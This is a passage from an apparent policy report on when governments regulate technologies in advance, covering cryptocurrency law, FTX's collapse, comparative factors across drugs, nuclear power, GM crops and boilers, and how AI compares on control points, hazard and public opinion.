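| Condition | Howey's citrus groves | Bitcoin | Telegram's Grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment of money | Yes | Yes, when someone buys it | Yes, $1.7 billion |
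| Common enterprise | Yes, the company pooled the fruit | Doubtful, since nobody pools the buyers' money | Yes, the money went into one project |
| Expectation of profit | Yes | Often | Yes, buyers hoped to resell at a higher price |
| Efforts of others | Yes, the company farmed the land | No, no company runs the network | Yes, Telegram had to build the network |
| Security? | Yes | No | Very probably |

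To finance its business, the messaging company Telegram sold about 2.9 billion tokens called Grams to 171 initial buyers. The SEC sued in October 2019, the month Telegram was due to deliver the Grams. Goodwin's *SEC Wins Injunctive Relief to Prevent Telegram's Distribution of $1.7 Billion* (2020) explains that a federal court blocked the delivery because the SEC would probably win under Howey. Telegram then agreed to return more than $1.2 billion and pay an $18.5 million penalty, according to the SEC's *Telegram to Return $1.2 Billion to Investors and Pay $18.5 Million Penalty* (2020).

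The SEC stopped Grams before the public could trade them, on the grounds that Telegram had not registered the sale. The timing looks precautionary, but the SEC did not have to show that Grams were dangerous. A company that registers a security must disclose its finances, plans and risks. The SEC checks the disclosure but does not judge whether the investment is a good one. So even as a security, the strictest category open to it, a token would not have needed anything like drug approval without a new statute.

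The test also gives sellers a reason to be vague. The SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) explains that a token sold with a detailed business plan, including milestones, staff and funding, is likely to be part of an investment contract. Vague promises probably don't create one, because no reasonable buyer would expect a profit from them. It also treats meme coins, tokens inspired by internet jokes, as collectibles outside securities law. This is a fair reading of Howey, but it means that buyers get the least disclosure when a token has little or no business plan behind it.

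### Two agencies and a decade of lawsuits

The first American rules on cryptocurrency targeted money laundering. Guidance from FinCEN (2013), the Treasury office that fights financial crime, exempted people who only used virtual currency. It classed businesses that exchanged the currency as money transmitters, so they had to register, keep records and report suspicious payments. An exchange could meet these requirements and still lose its customers' savings. In February 2014 Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had once handled most bitcoin trading, went bankrupt after losing track of about 850,000 bitcoins.

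In 2015 New York introduced the BitLicense, which required cryptocurrency businesses serving New Yorkers to obtain a licence, hold capital and protect customers' assets. They also needed the regulator's written approval before introducing a materially new product, which is the closest any American government has come to approving cryptocurrency products one by one. Several exchanges left the state in protest. In 2020 New York began letting licensed firms approve new coins themselves under a policy the regulator had accepted.

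At the federal level, the CFTC declared bitcoin a commodity in 2015. In 2017 the SEC concluded that tokens sold by The DAO, an investment fund run by software, were securities. For the next seven years the SEC applied the Howey test mostly by suing companies. The industry called this "regulation by enforcement" and complained that nobody could learn the rules without going to court.

The complaint was partly justified. In March 2023 New York's attorney general argued in one lawsuit that ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, was a security, and the CFTC argued in another that it was a commodity. That July a federal judge ruled that the company Ripple's direct sales of its token, XRP, to institutions were securities sales, but that its anonymous sales on exchanges were not. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, replied to such complaints that most tokens were plainly securities and that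 companies simply disliked the consequences. The Telegram case supports him, since Grams easily met the old test.

After President Trump took office in 2025, the SEC dropped many of its cryptocurrency cases. Its March 2026 interpretation lists 16 tokens, including bitcoin, ether and XRP, as examples of digital commodities. The industry wanted a statute because a future SEC could replace that interpretation.

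### What the collapse of FTX cost

FTX, based in the Bahamas, was one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges and was valued at $32 billion in early 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research, which secretly borrowed FTX customers' deposits. In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

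A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The judge who sentenced him to 25 years in prison put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors in FTX and $1.3 billion for Alameda's lenders.

The bankruptcy plan promised most customers about 119 per cent of what their accounts had been worth on the day FTX failed. The plan valued a bitcoin at about $16,900, so a customer who held one was due about $20,000, at a time when buying it back would have cost more than $60,000.

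Two parts of FTX did much better than the rest. Its Japanese subsidiary had to keep customers' assets separate from its own, and customers could withdraw them starting in February 2023. LedgerX, a derivatives business supervised by the CFTC, stayed solvent. This suggests that ordinary rules on holding customers' assets would have prevented most of the losses, even if no regulator had judged the tokens themselves.

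### What Congress did next

The United States first responded to FTX's collapse with stricter enforcement. In 2023 the SEC sued Coinbase and Binance, two of the largest exchanges. In Congress, the collapse embarrassed supporters of a bill that would have given the CFTC power over cash trading in bitcoin and similar tokens, because Bankman-Fried had lobbied for it. But lawmakers kept pursuing the idea, and by 2025 they were working on two laws that the industry broadly supported.

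The GENIUS Act of July 2025 covers stablecoins, tokens that keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. It cleared a key Senate vote by 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour, according to American Banker's *Senate stablecoin bill passes a key procedural vote*. With some exceptions, only approved issuers may supply stablecoins to Americans. These issuers must be subsidiaries of insured banks or companies that qualify under federal or state rules, as Congress Docket's *Motion to Invoke Cloture on the Motion to Proceed to S. 1582* (2025) summarises. Issuers must also hold a dollar of safe assets, such as cash or short-term government debt, for every dollar of stablecoins. The law takes effect by 18 January 2027.

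Stablecoin issuers may not pay interest to people just for holding the coins. An issuer with $100 billion of stablecoins in circulation that earned 4 per cent on its reserves would therefore keep $4 billion a year, less its costs. Banks supported the ban on interest because they feared that customers would otherwise move their deposits into stablecoins.

The second bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, would settle the contest between the agencies mostly in the CFTC's favour. The House passed it by 294 to 134 in July 2025. According to Congress Docket's *On Passage* (2025), the CFTC would regulate exchanges, brokers and dealers in digital commodities. One way a token could qualify for trading is by having a "mature" blockchain, which roughly means one that no single group controls. Under the House version, the SEC would have 60 days to challenge a claim of maturity. The procedure resembles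 the one in the 1938 drug law, except that the SEC would check who controls the token rather than whether it is safe to buy.

The bill then cleared the Senate Agriculture Committee in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and the Senate Banking Committee later advanced it by 15 votes to 9. On 15 September it fell short of the 60 votes it needed on the Senate floor. Every Democrat who voted opposed it, as did four Republicans, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*. One of the four, Thom Tillis, switched his vote to no for procedural reasons, changing the count from 50 to 49 in favour to 50 to 49 against.

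Law360's *Dems Block Crypto Bill Over Ethics Concerns* attributes the Democrats' opposition to weak ethics provisions. President Trump and his family had gone into the cryptocurrency business. The other three Republicans worried that the bill would hurt lending by community banks.

Democrats won the Senate in November. According to an industry report described in Bulusu's *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process* (2026), the cryptocurrency bill could still pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January, but probably would not. In early December Patrick Witt, a former White House adviser on cryptocurrency, put the chance of reviving even parts of the bill below 50 per cent (Basis Desk, *Patrick Witt*, 2026). Unless Congress passes the bill before 3 January, supporters will have to introduce a new one.

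### Why the scandal did not lead to product approval

The people who lost money at FTX had chosen to take a risk. Surveys at the time found that about one American adult in six had ever owned cryptocurrency, so most voters had lost nothing. The collapse also looked like ordinary theft, and prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried within five weeks of the bankruptcy. It had exposed a dishonest company rather than a dangerous product like thalidomide, and existing criminal law seemed able to deal with the dishonesty.

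The damage also stayed mostly within the industry. Cryptocurrencies lost about $2 trillion in value between November 2021 and the end of 2022, but the government did not have to rescue a major bank as a result. Regulators had discouraged banks from holding tokens, and few did. Silvergate, a small Californian bank that specialised in cryptocurrency companies, closed in March 2023 after those companies withdrew most of their deposits, but it repaid its depositors in full.

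These facts help explain why hardly anyone in Congress proposed drug-style approval, but not why American policy turned in the industry's favour. Buyers were just as willing and banks just as sheltered in 2023, when the SEC was suing exchanges. Between 2023 and 2025, prices recovered, the presidency changed hands, and the industry became one of the largest spenders in American politics.

The cryptocurrency industry spent $133 million on congressional races in the 2024 elections, according to *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026). Most of that money went through Fairshake, a political action committee, and its two affiliates. Fairshake was funded mainly by Coinbase, Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Federal Election Commission filings show that one affiliate spent about $40 million supporting the Republican who defeated Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the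 Senate Banking Committee and was a leading critic of the industry. They also show that Fairshake itself spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost a Senate primary in California. The groups' advertisements seldom mentioned cryptocurrency.

It is hard to tell how much this spending achieved. Brown lost by less than four percentage points in a state that Trump won by eleven, so he might have lost anyway. Davis-Diver argues that the industry usually backs candidates who would win anyway, which would make its record look better than it is. But spending can also work by frightening politicians who have not yet been targeted, and election results would not show that.

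Votes in Congress suggest that the money had a limited effect. The industry spent about $10 million on each of two Democrats elected to the Senate in 2024, Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin. Both joined 16 other Democrats in voting for the stablecoin law, but neither voted to advance the market bill in September 2026, although the industry had by then spent $206 million on the midterm elections. Money seems to have helped most when a bill had few organised opponents, and much less once banks objected and the president's own business interests had made the subject partisan.

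Companies also wanted some regulation. Coinbase had petitioned the SEC for new rules in July 2022, four months before FTX failed. In NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), the company's vice chair, Ryan VanGrack, says people should want cryptocurrency regulated whether they love it or hate it. Pension funds and banks hesitate to buy assets with unclear legal status, and after FTX many ordinary customers wanted reassurance too. A licence also costs a large exchange less, relative to its size, than it costs a small rival. Drug makers in the 1930s already had their customers' trust, so they had less to gain from new rules than cryptocurrency companies did, and more to lose.

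This motive probably best explains the content of the laws. The industry wanted rules on who may issue and trade tokens, but did not want a regulator to decide whether each token was worth buying. Its own bills advanced because they were the most developed proposals in Congress when politicians became ready to act.

### China's ban and Europe's licences

China reached step 5 on the precaution scale in stages. It barred banks from handling bitcoin in 2013 and closed exchanges and banned token sales in 2017. In September 2021 the central bank and nine other authorities declared all cryptocurrency business illegal, and the government moved to shut down mining, in which computers earn new coins by helping to maintain the ledger.

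China's official reasons for banning cryptocurrency included fraud, gambling, money laundering and wasted electricity. Other countries had the same problems, but most did not impose a ban. China differed in its strict capital controls, which normally let citizens convert only $50,000 worth of yuan into foreign currency each year. Cryptocurrency offered a way around that limit. The central bank had also begun testing its own digital yuan in 2020 and had little reason to welcome private competitors. The ban therefore seems to have protected the state's control over money at least as much as it protected investors.

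Some miners evaded even this ban. Researchers at Cambridge found that China's recorded share of global bitcoin mining fell from about three-quarters in 2019 to zero in the summer of 2021, but was back to about a fifth by January 2022 as miners continued in secret.

The EU adopted its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation in 2023. Facebook helped trigger it in 2019 by announcing plans for a global currency called Libra. Finance ministers feared that a company with billions of users could create a rival to the euro. The Commission proposed the regulation in 2020, and negotiators had agreed on the main points by June 2022, so the collapse of FTX later that year did not cause it.

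The regulation covers tokens that existing financial law does not. The issuer of an ordinary token must send a disclosure document to a national regulator at least 20 working days before publishing it, but does not need the regulator's approval. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers do need authorisation, and an exchange authorised in one member state can operate in all 27. The regulation also gave companies the legitimacy they wanted.

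Like China, the EU protected its own currency, though much more mildly. The issuer of a dollar stablecoin must stop creating new coins if people in the euro area use it for more than a million payments a day, worth more than €200 million in total. The EU wrote a new law for tokens that fitted no existing category, as it had for genetically modified crops, and so avoided a contest like the one between the SEC and the CFTC.

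### Whether the new laws make a risky product look safe

Some critics think cryptocurrency should have received no rules of its own. Days after FTX failed, the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz urged governments to "let crypto burn". They argued that regulation would make a speculative product look respectable and draw it into the banking system, where its failures could harm everyone. Davis-Diver similarly thinks the market bill would make an industry full of fraud look legitimate. Other critics accept the need for a law but object to the bill's choice of regulator. NPR reports that they suspect the industry prefers the CFTC because it is far smaller than the SEC. Industry executives deny this.

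Supporters reply that millions of people already own cryptocurrency and will keep buying it whether or not Congress approves. Their case is helped by the fact that a simple custody rule protected FTX's Japanese customers from theft. But a custody rule can't protect anyone from a token whose price falls to nothing, and a buyer who sees an exchange's federal licence may not distinguish between the two risks.

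Some evidence also supports the critics' worry about banks. Circle, which issues the second-largest stablecoin, had $3.3 billion of its reserves in Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed in March 2023. The coin fell below 90 cents and recovered only after the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits. The GENIUS Act makes reserves safer but allows banks to issue stablecoins themselves, so a future run on a stablecoin could do more damage outside the industry than FTX's collapse did.

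## Which factors predicted the outcome

The five histories suggest seven factors that might lead a government to regulate a technology before anyone has proved harm. No single factor sorts the cases correctly. The two most useful are whether regulators have a control point and how much a rule would take away from people and companies already using the technology.

The table below codes each case at the time of the main debate over its rules. "Yes" means the following for each factor:

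- Large hazard: one product or accident had killed at least 100 people, or officials thought it could.
- Dreaded and unfamiliar: people in surveys rated the technology high on both, even if the survey came later.
- Event with a bill ready: a disaster, scandal or disclosure occurred when a detailed proposal for rules already existed.
- Weak opposition: no organised industry expected to lose heavily from the rules.
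- Few users: fewer than one adult in 100 used the technology.
- Control point: a regulator could stop the technology at a factory, a site or a small group of suppliers.
- Existing category: an agency already had legal authority over products of that kind.

"Partly" means a case meets only some of the condition. For example, a regulator can stop a cryptocurrency exchange but not the Bitcoin network.

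| Case | Large hazard | Dreaded and unfamiliar | Event with a bill ready | Weak opposition | Few users | Control point | Existing category | Step on the precaution scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, US, 1938–62 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | 3, then 4 |
| Nuclear power, US, 1954 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Modified crops, US, 1986–92 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 to 4 |
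| Modified crops, EU, 1990–2003 | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | 4; 5 in some countries |
| Social media, US and EU, 2004–22 | Disputed | No survey | Yes, in 2021 | No | No | No | No | 0 to 2 |
| Cryptocurrency, US, 2013–26 | No | No survey | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | 2; 4 for stablecoins |
| Cryptocurrency, EU, 2019–23 | No | No survey | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | 3 to 4 |
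| Cryptocurrency, China, 2013–21 | No | No survey | No | No | Unclear | Partly | Yes | 5 |

These codes are judgements, and another scorer could reasonably change several of them. For instance, the code for dread of nuclear power relies on surveys taken more than two decades after Congress required licences.

### How each factor performed

The size of a hazard is a poor predictor of how strictly it is regulated. The EU required approval for genetically modified crops although nobody had shown that they had killed anyone, and China banned cryptocurrency, which threatens savings rather than lives. Some large hazards, such as radon in British homes, have gone without strict rules.

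Dread was also a poor predictor of regulation. Americans rated gene technology much as they rated nuclear power, yet the US government made safety consultation on genetically modified food voluntary. People did not dread antibiotics, but new antibiotics still needed approval.

A disaster that happens when a bill is ready helps predict when a law will pass and what it will contain, but not how strict it will be. Congress required licenses for nuclear reactors without a triggering event, and the EU did the same when it first required approval for modified crops in 1990. A bill was already before Congress when FTX collapsed, but Congress later required licenses for stablecoin issuers and did not require approval of each token.

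Weak industry opposition predicted precautionary regulation in more of the cases. Nuclear companies and European cryptocurrency exchanges gained from licensing, while American seed companies and social media platforms had much to lose from strict rules and faced lighter ones. The exceptions are American drug makers, who fought reform and lost, and Chinese exchanges, which the government closed.

The number of people who would lose something they already use seems to matter more than the total number of users. Nearly everyone took medicines when the US passed its 1938 drug act, and many Europeans owned cryptocurrency when the EU decided to license exchanges, but neither law took much away from them. The 1938 act exempted drugs already on sale if their labels made the same claims as before, and the European rules let people keep their tokens. In 1962 Congress told the FDA to check whether drugs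 approved since 1938 worked, but most of them stayed on sale during the review. Restricting social media, by contrast, would have taken away something that most adults already used.

Every technology that reached step 4 had at least a partial control point. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and also concluded that effective governance mostly relies on monitoring and controlling physical assets. But a control point is not enough, since American regulators could have stopped modified seed as easily as European regulators. A government can also adopt a strict rule without a control point, as Australia did with its age limit for social media, but most children below the limit kept using the platforms.

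A control point can be small or non-physical, such as a research grant. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, contrast the huge secret sites of the wartime bomb project with early gene research, which needed only benchtop equipment in ordinary city laboratories. The NIH could still control much of that research through its grants. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, went further and required inspections of every such laboratory there.

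An existing legal category determined which rules applied, but not how strict they were. Reactors and most cryptocurrency both fit existing categories, yet reactors reached step 4 and most cryptocurrency only step 2. Strictness depended on whether the category already required approval. In the United States, maize that makes its own insecticide had to be registered under pesticide law but did not need approval under food law. Kreps (2024), in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, argues that Congress usually writes a new law for a new technology only when no existing statute fits, as with nuclear weapons in 1946. The stablecoin law of 2025 is a counterexample, because several agencies already claimed authority over cryptocurrency. The EU wrote new laws for both modified crops and cryptocurrency, and both were stricter than the American rules.

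### Same technology, different rules

Comparing two places that regulate the same technology is a better test, because the hazard is the same in both.

The United States, which already had a reform bill in Congress, tightened its drug laws sooner than Britain, which had far more thalidomide victims. This supports the view that preparation affects the timing of regulation more than the number of victims does.

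Germany banned nuclear power and France did not, although both countries licensed reactors and both saw the same accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. These shared accidents and control points therefore can't explain the difference. Germany had a Green party in government, plenty of coal, and courts and state governments that could delay a plant.

The contrast over genetically modified crops is harder to interpret because several factors differed at once. Europe had just been through the mad cow crisis, its biotechnology industry was smaller, and its approval procedure let a minority of governments block a crop. Each of these made strict rules more likely, and we can't tell their effects apart using any other pair of cases.

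A government may also regulate a technology early to protect its own power, regardless of the danger to the public. The table leaves out this factor, but it applies to cryptocurrency, where China's ban and the EU's milder limit on dollar stablecoins protected official control over money.

### Whether precaution follows real danger

Perhaps governments regulate the most dangerous technologies most strictly. Nuclear power is a good test because researchers have estimated how many deaths each source of electricity causes. The figures below are from Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* and include deaths from accidents and air pollution. A terawatt-hour is roughly the electricity that 150,000 people in the EU use in a year.

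| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure is based on an assumed 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, where nearly all the deaths resulted from the evacuation rather than radiation. Dividing the total by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that nuclear plants generated between 1965 and 2021 gives 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour. Some estimates for Chernobyl are much higher, but nuclear power would have had to kill about 2.4 million people to match coal's death rate. That is equivalent to about 700 accidents as deadly as the worst one the AEC imagined in 1957.

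The coal figure is probably too low. Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) still takes its fossil-fuel rates from a 2007 study of European plants, which have good pollution controls. More recent research on air pollution suggests a worldwide rate four to nine times higher.

Strict rules may be one reason nuclear power has killed so few people, so its low death rate doesn't show that the rules were unnecessary. Governments may also have good reasons to worry more about a single catastrophe than about the same number of scattered deaths. But dams can fail catastrophically too. The collapse of the Banqiao dam in China in 1975 killed about 171,000 people, more than 60 times the total assumed for Chernobyl and Fukushima. Actual deaths therefore don't explain why Germany closed its last reactors while it was still running dams and burning coal.

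A more sophisticated version of the argument comes from the economist Steven Shavell. In this version, governments regulate in advance where lawsuits would work badly. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, an article published in a law journal the following year, identifies four conditions that decide between the two:

- Knowledge. Rules work better if the regulator knows more about the risk than the company does.
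- Ability to pay. Lawsuits deter too little if the harm could exceed everything the company owns.
- Chance of escaping suit. Lawsuits also deter too little if victims cannot identify who harmed them or prove it.
- Administrative cost. Lawsuits cost money mainly when harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to check everyone.

To combine the second and third conditions, suppose an accident does harm *h*, the company has assets *A*, and victims succeed in suing with probability *q*. The company expects to pay *q* times the smaller of *h* and *A*. Shavell (2008) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that courts can correct for a low *q* by raising damages to *h*/*q*. They can do little about a low *A*, because a company can't pay more than it has.

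Under the 1957 liability cap, victims of the worst nuclear accident the Atomic Energy Commission imagined could have recovered at most 8 per cent of the damage. The government had promised most of that money, so private insurers would have paid for less than 1 per cent of the damage. Advance rules therefore made sense for reactors. They also made sense for drugs, because a patient often cannot tell whether a medicine or an illness caused an injury.

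Shavell concluded that governments' choices between lawsuits and regulation had been, broadly, "socially rational", but social media is hard to reconcile with this. The companies knew far more about their products than any regulator did, which favours lawsuits, but Section 230 blocked most lawsuits over what users posted. The United States therefore relied on neither method for most of the period. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both together is generally best, so using neither is hard to defend unless the harm was trivial.

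He also takes the law as given, although Congress weakened lawsuits against both nuclear companies and websites. His conditions can't easily explain why Europe and America treated the same seed differently. They seem better at describing where advance rules are useful than where governments adopt them.

### Trying the factors on other technologies

The table suggests that a technology will need approval before release if there is a control point and if the requirement would take little from existing users and companies. This simple rule correctly predicts three of six further cases: French boilers, British boilers and American aviation. It is wrong about American steamboats and e-cigarettes, and at best half right about nanotechnology. Anyone who proposes such a rule today already knows how these cases ended, so even this modest score probably overstates how well the rule predicts.

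Steam boilers are the best of the six cases because France and Britain faced the same hazard. In *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, Fressoz describes how France imposed standards in 1823, when it had about 200 steam engines and no boiler had caused an accident there. Government engineers checked each boiler, stamped its safety valves and inspected it every year. Britain had thousands of boilers by 1817, when Parliament rejected a bill to regulate those on steamboats. Applying a standard to old boilers would have been impractical, and exempting them would have given their owners an unfair advantage over newcomers. Britain did not regulate industrial boilers until 1902.

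Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports 3 recorded deaths from boiler explosions in 1800–09 and 710 in the 1860s. Between 1863 and 1868, more people died from boiler explosions than as passengers on the whole British railway network. Parliament held five inquiries between 1817 and 1870, so the country had disasters, proposals and control points for decades without adopting regular state inspection.

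France and Britain differed in more than their number of boilers. French officials trusted scientists to calculate a safe design, while British owners objected to inspectors on their property. Private insurers in Britain also did some of a regulator's work by inspecting boilers and charging more for old ones. By the 1880s they covered about half of the country's 100,000 boilers.

The French standards were also less hostile to industry than they look. The interior minister first decided to ban high-pressure engines near homes, which would have kept them out of cities. Industrialists protested, and the Academy of Sciences wrote safety standards as a compromise. Fressoz argues that standards like these made dangerous equipment legitimate in the middle of towns. Critics of cryptocurrency licences make a similar argument.

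American steamboats contradict the rule. Hundreds were in service by April 1838, when the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Within months, Congress required inspections and licences. The harm was already well known, so the law was strict rather than precautionary. It was also vague, and *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of steamboat accidents, finds that it did not reduce explosions. A more detailed law in 1852 did reduce them, although boilers had been getting safer per mile travelled from the beginning.

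Aviation companies asked to be regulated. According to FAA (2012), a short history from the Federal Aviation Administration, industry leaders urged Congress to pass the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aeroplanes could not reach their commercial potential without it. FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a biography of the first federal aviation regulator, explains that planes and pilots in interstate trade then needed licences. People already flying needed them too, but those who applied on time could carry on until July 1927. Few people flew, and the companies expected licensing to bring them more passengers. Cryptocurrency exchanges later wanted licences for much the same reason.

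In 2016, when e-cigarettes already had millions of American users, the FDA began requiring approval for them. This was stricter than their wide use would have predicted, and their legal category explains why. A 2009 law already required approval for new tobacco products, and in 2010 a federal appeals court decided that e-cigarettes were tobacco products unless their makers sold them as a treatment. Drones also fell into a regulated category, because aviation law already covered aircraft. Adam Thierer, an advocate of light regulation, says in *When Innovation Breaks Rules* that some technologies are "born free" while drones were born into "regulatory captivity".

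Nanotechnology, which uses extremely small particles, had factories that regulators could inspect and few consumers who would notice a restriction. The rule therefore predicts that its products would need approval. In America, the EPA decided in 2008 that a tiny version of a chemical already on sale was not a new chemical, so companies could sell many products without even notifying the agency in advance. The EU requires companies to notify it six months before selling most cosmetics that contain nanomaterials. Marchant argues in *Lessons for New Technologies* that regulators, activists and journalists have stigmatised nanotechnology and biotechnology even though both are at least as safe as existing technologies. America's fairly mild treatment of nanomaterials gives only limited support to this claim of stigma.

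The wrong predictions for e-cigarettes and nanotechnology both suggest adding a third condition, that the technology belongs to a category that already requires approval. This would correct the prediction for e-cigarettes, but they could no longer be used to test the rule, because it would have been changed to fit them.

### What loosened the older regimes

| Regime | Who pressed for change | What became easier | What remained |
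|---|---|---|---|
| NIH rules on gene research, 1976 | Researchers | Most experiments became exempt by the early 1980s | Safeguards for the riskiest work |
| US drug approval, 1962 | AIDS patients and drug companies | Faster reviews and, for serious illnesses, indirect evidence | Approval before sale |
| US reactor licensing, 1954 | Electricity users and politicians of both parties | Shorter hearings and rules suited to new designs | A licence for every reactor |
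| EU rules on modified crops, 1990 | Farmers' organisations and plant breeders | No safety assessment for many edited plants from 2028 | Separate approval for crops with genes from unrelated species |

A good safety record was not enough to loosen these regimes. By 2010, reviews had found little evidence of harm from eating genetically modified crops, but the EU did not change its law until 2026, once farmers' organisations wanted the new plants. American reactors ran for four decades after Three Mile Island before Congress pushed hard for easier licensing. In both cases, the rules changed when an organised group could point to something it was losing through delay.

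Governments usually kept the approval requirement and reduced the time or evidence needed to satisfy it. This is safer for politicians, who would get the blame if they abolished approval and a disaster followed. The EU went further by dropping the safety assessment for a class of plants, but officials must still confirm that each new plant belongs to that class.

The NIH moved fastest because it could rewrite its own guidelines. American drug rules took 26 years to loosen noticeably, and the EU's crop rules took 36. The comparison is imperfect because laboratory work exposes fewer people than food or medicine does, but it suggests that statutory rules last longer than agency guidelines, whether or not the original fears prove justified.

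### How little eight cases can prove

Seven yes-or-no factors can combine in 128 ways, and the table has only eight rows. Suppose five rows count as precautionary and the other three, social media and the two mixed American cases, do not. There are 56 ways to choose five rows out of eight, so a meaningless factor with five "yes" entries has a 1 in 56 chance of matching the outcome perfectly. With seven such factors, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is about 12 per cent. Flexible coding raises that chance. The rows also aren't independent, because governments watch and copy each other.

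All five technologies are also famous, which makes them a biased sample of the risks governments face. The random sample of 100 risks described earlier avoids this problem, but nobody appears to have coded it for these factors.

Some of the factors cannot be separated. A new technology usually has both few users and a weak industry, so nobody can tell from these cases which of the two makes rules easier to pass. In both EU cases, the law was newly written and the outcome was stricter than in America, which could reflect the law, European politics or public distrust.

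The control point has the same problem, although it is one of the two best predictors. Every technology in the table with a full control point is a physical product from the twentieth century, and every technology without one is software that spread after 2000. Governments may have treated software lightly because it was hard to stop, because it seemed unlikely to injure anyone, or because politicians had become more reluctant to regulate. E-cigarettes help a little in separating these explanations, since they are physical products that many small firms can import. The FDA required approval for them, but shops were still selling large numbers of unapproved ones years later.

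## How AI compares on those factors

AI is software, like social media and cryptocurrency, but its most advanced models come from a few companies that need huge numbers of scarce chips. This gives governments a control point for new frontier models (general-purpose models about as capable as the best in existence). A rule on new models would also take little away from people who use existing ones. The two most useful factors therefore favour precautionary regulation of new frontier models, but not of models that people have already downloaded.

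### The size of the hazard

Nobody has reported an AI accident that killed 100 people, the threshold used for the older cases, but officials worry about much worse. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, summarises the dangers in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, including help with biological and chemical attacks and loss of control over advanced systems.

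The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, reports the objection that there is "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI comparable to that of nuclear weapons. No event has demonstrated the dangers of AI as Hiroshima demonstrated those of the bomb. Her essay dates from around 2024, and the events of 2026 have made some kinds of misuse more believable, but fears of mass death from AI still rest on forecasts, as fears about reactors did in the 1950s.

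### Whether people dread AI

In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. About 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally. The share who were more concerned than excited had been 37 per cent in 2021. Nearly all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since then, although AI has become far more capable.

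Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that worded such questions differently. Many people chose a middle answer when there was one, which reduced the share with a positive view, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

Other polls come closer to measuring dread. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that about eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. These answers suggest that people see AI as potentially catastrophic and hard to control, two of the traits that make up dread. But a question that mentions human survival can prompt people to say they are concerned.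 These questions also didn't ask people to rate AI alongside other hazards, so the answers can't show whether people dread it more than nuclear power.

AI's unfamiliarity is harder to judge. Many people use AI every day, but the dimension also covers delayed effects and gaps in scientific knowledge, and AI's own developers often can't explain why a model misbehaved. AI probably scores high on dread and somewhere in the middle on unfamiliarity. Dread was a poor predictor in the older cases, so these scores are little help in predicting how strict the rules will be.

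### Whether voters treat AI as a priority

Two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12 per cent want less, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. Majorities of Democrats (74 per cent), independents (56 per cent) and Republicans (61 per cent) want more. But Republicans are much less likely than Democrats to call AI's risks very serious (29 per cent compared with 53 per cent), according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

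Polls about the November 2026 midterm elections seem to disagree about how much AI mattered. Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that AI was the main reason for only 1 per cent of votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). An NBC poll in October found that 3 per cent of voters considered AI data centres the country's most important issue. Yet in NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

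The pollsters asked different questions. A voter who ranks inflation first and AI fifth won't name AI when asked for one top issue, but may well call it important when asked about each issue in turn. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many voters blame for higher electricity bills. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that data centres mattered a great deal, but concedes that Democrats who featured them in advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. AI regulation therefore looks popular but seldom decisive, and as with American gun laws, public concern may not be enough to produce strict rules.

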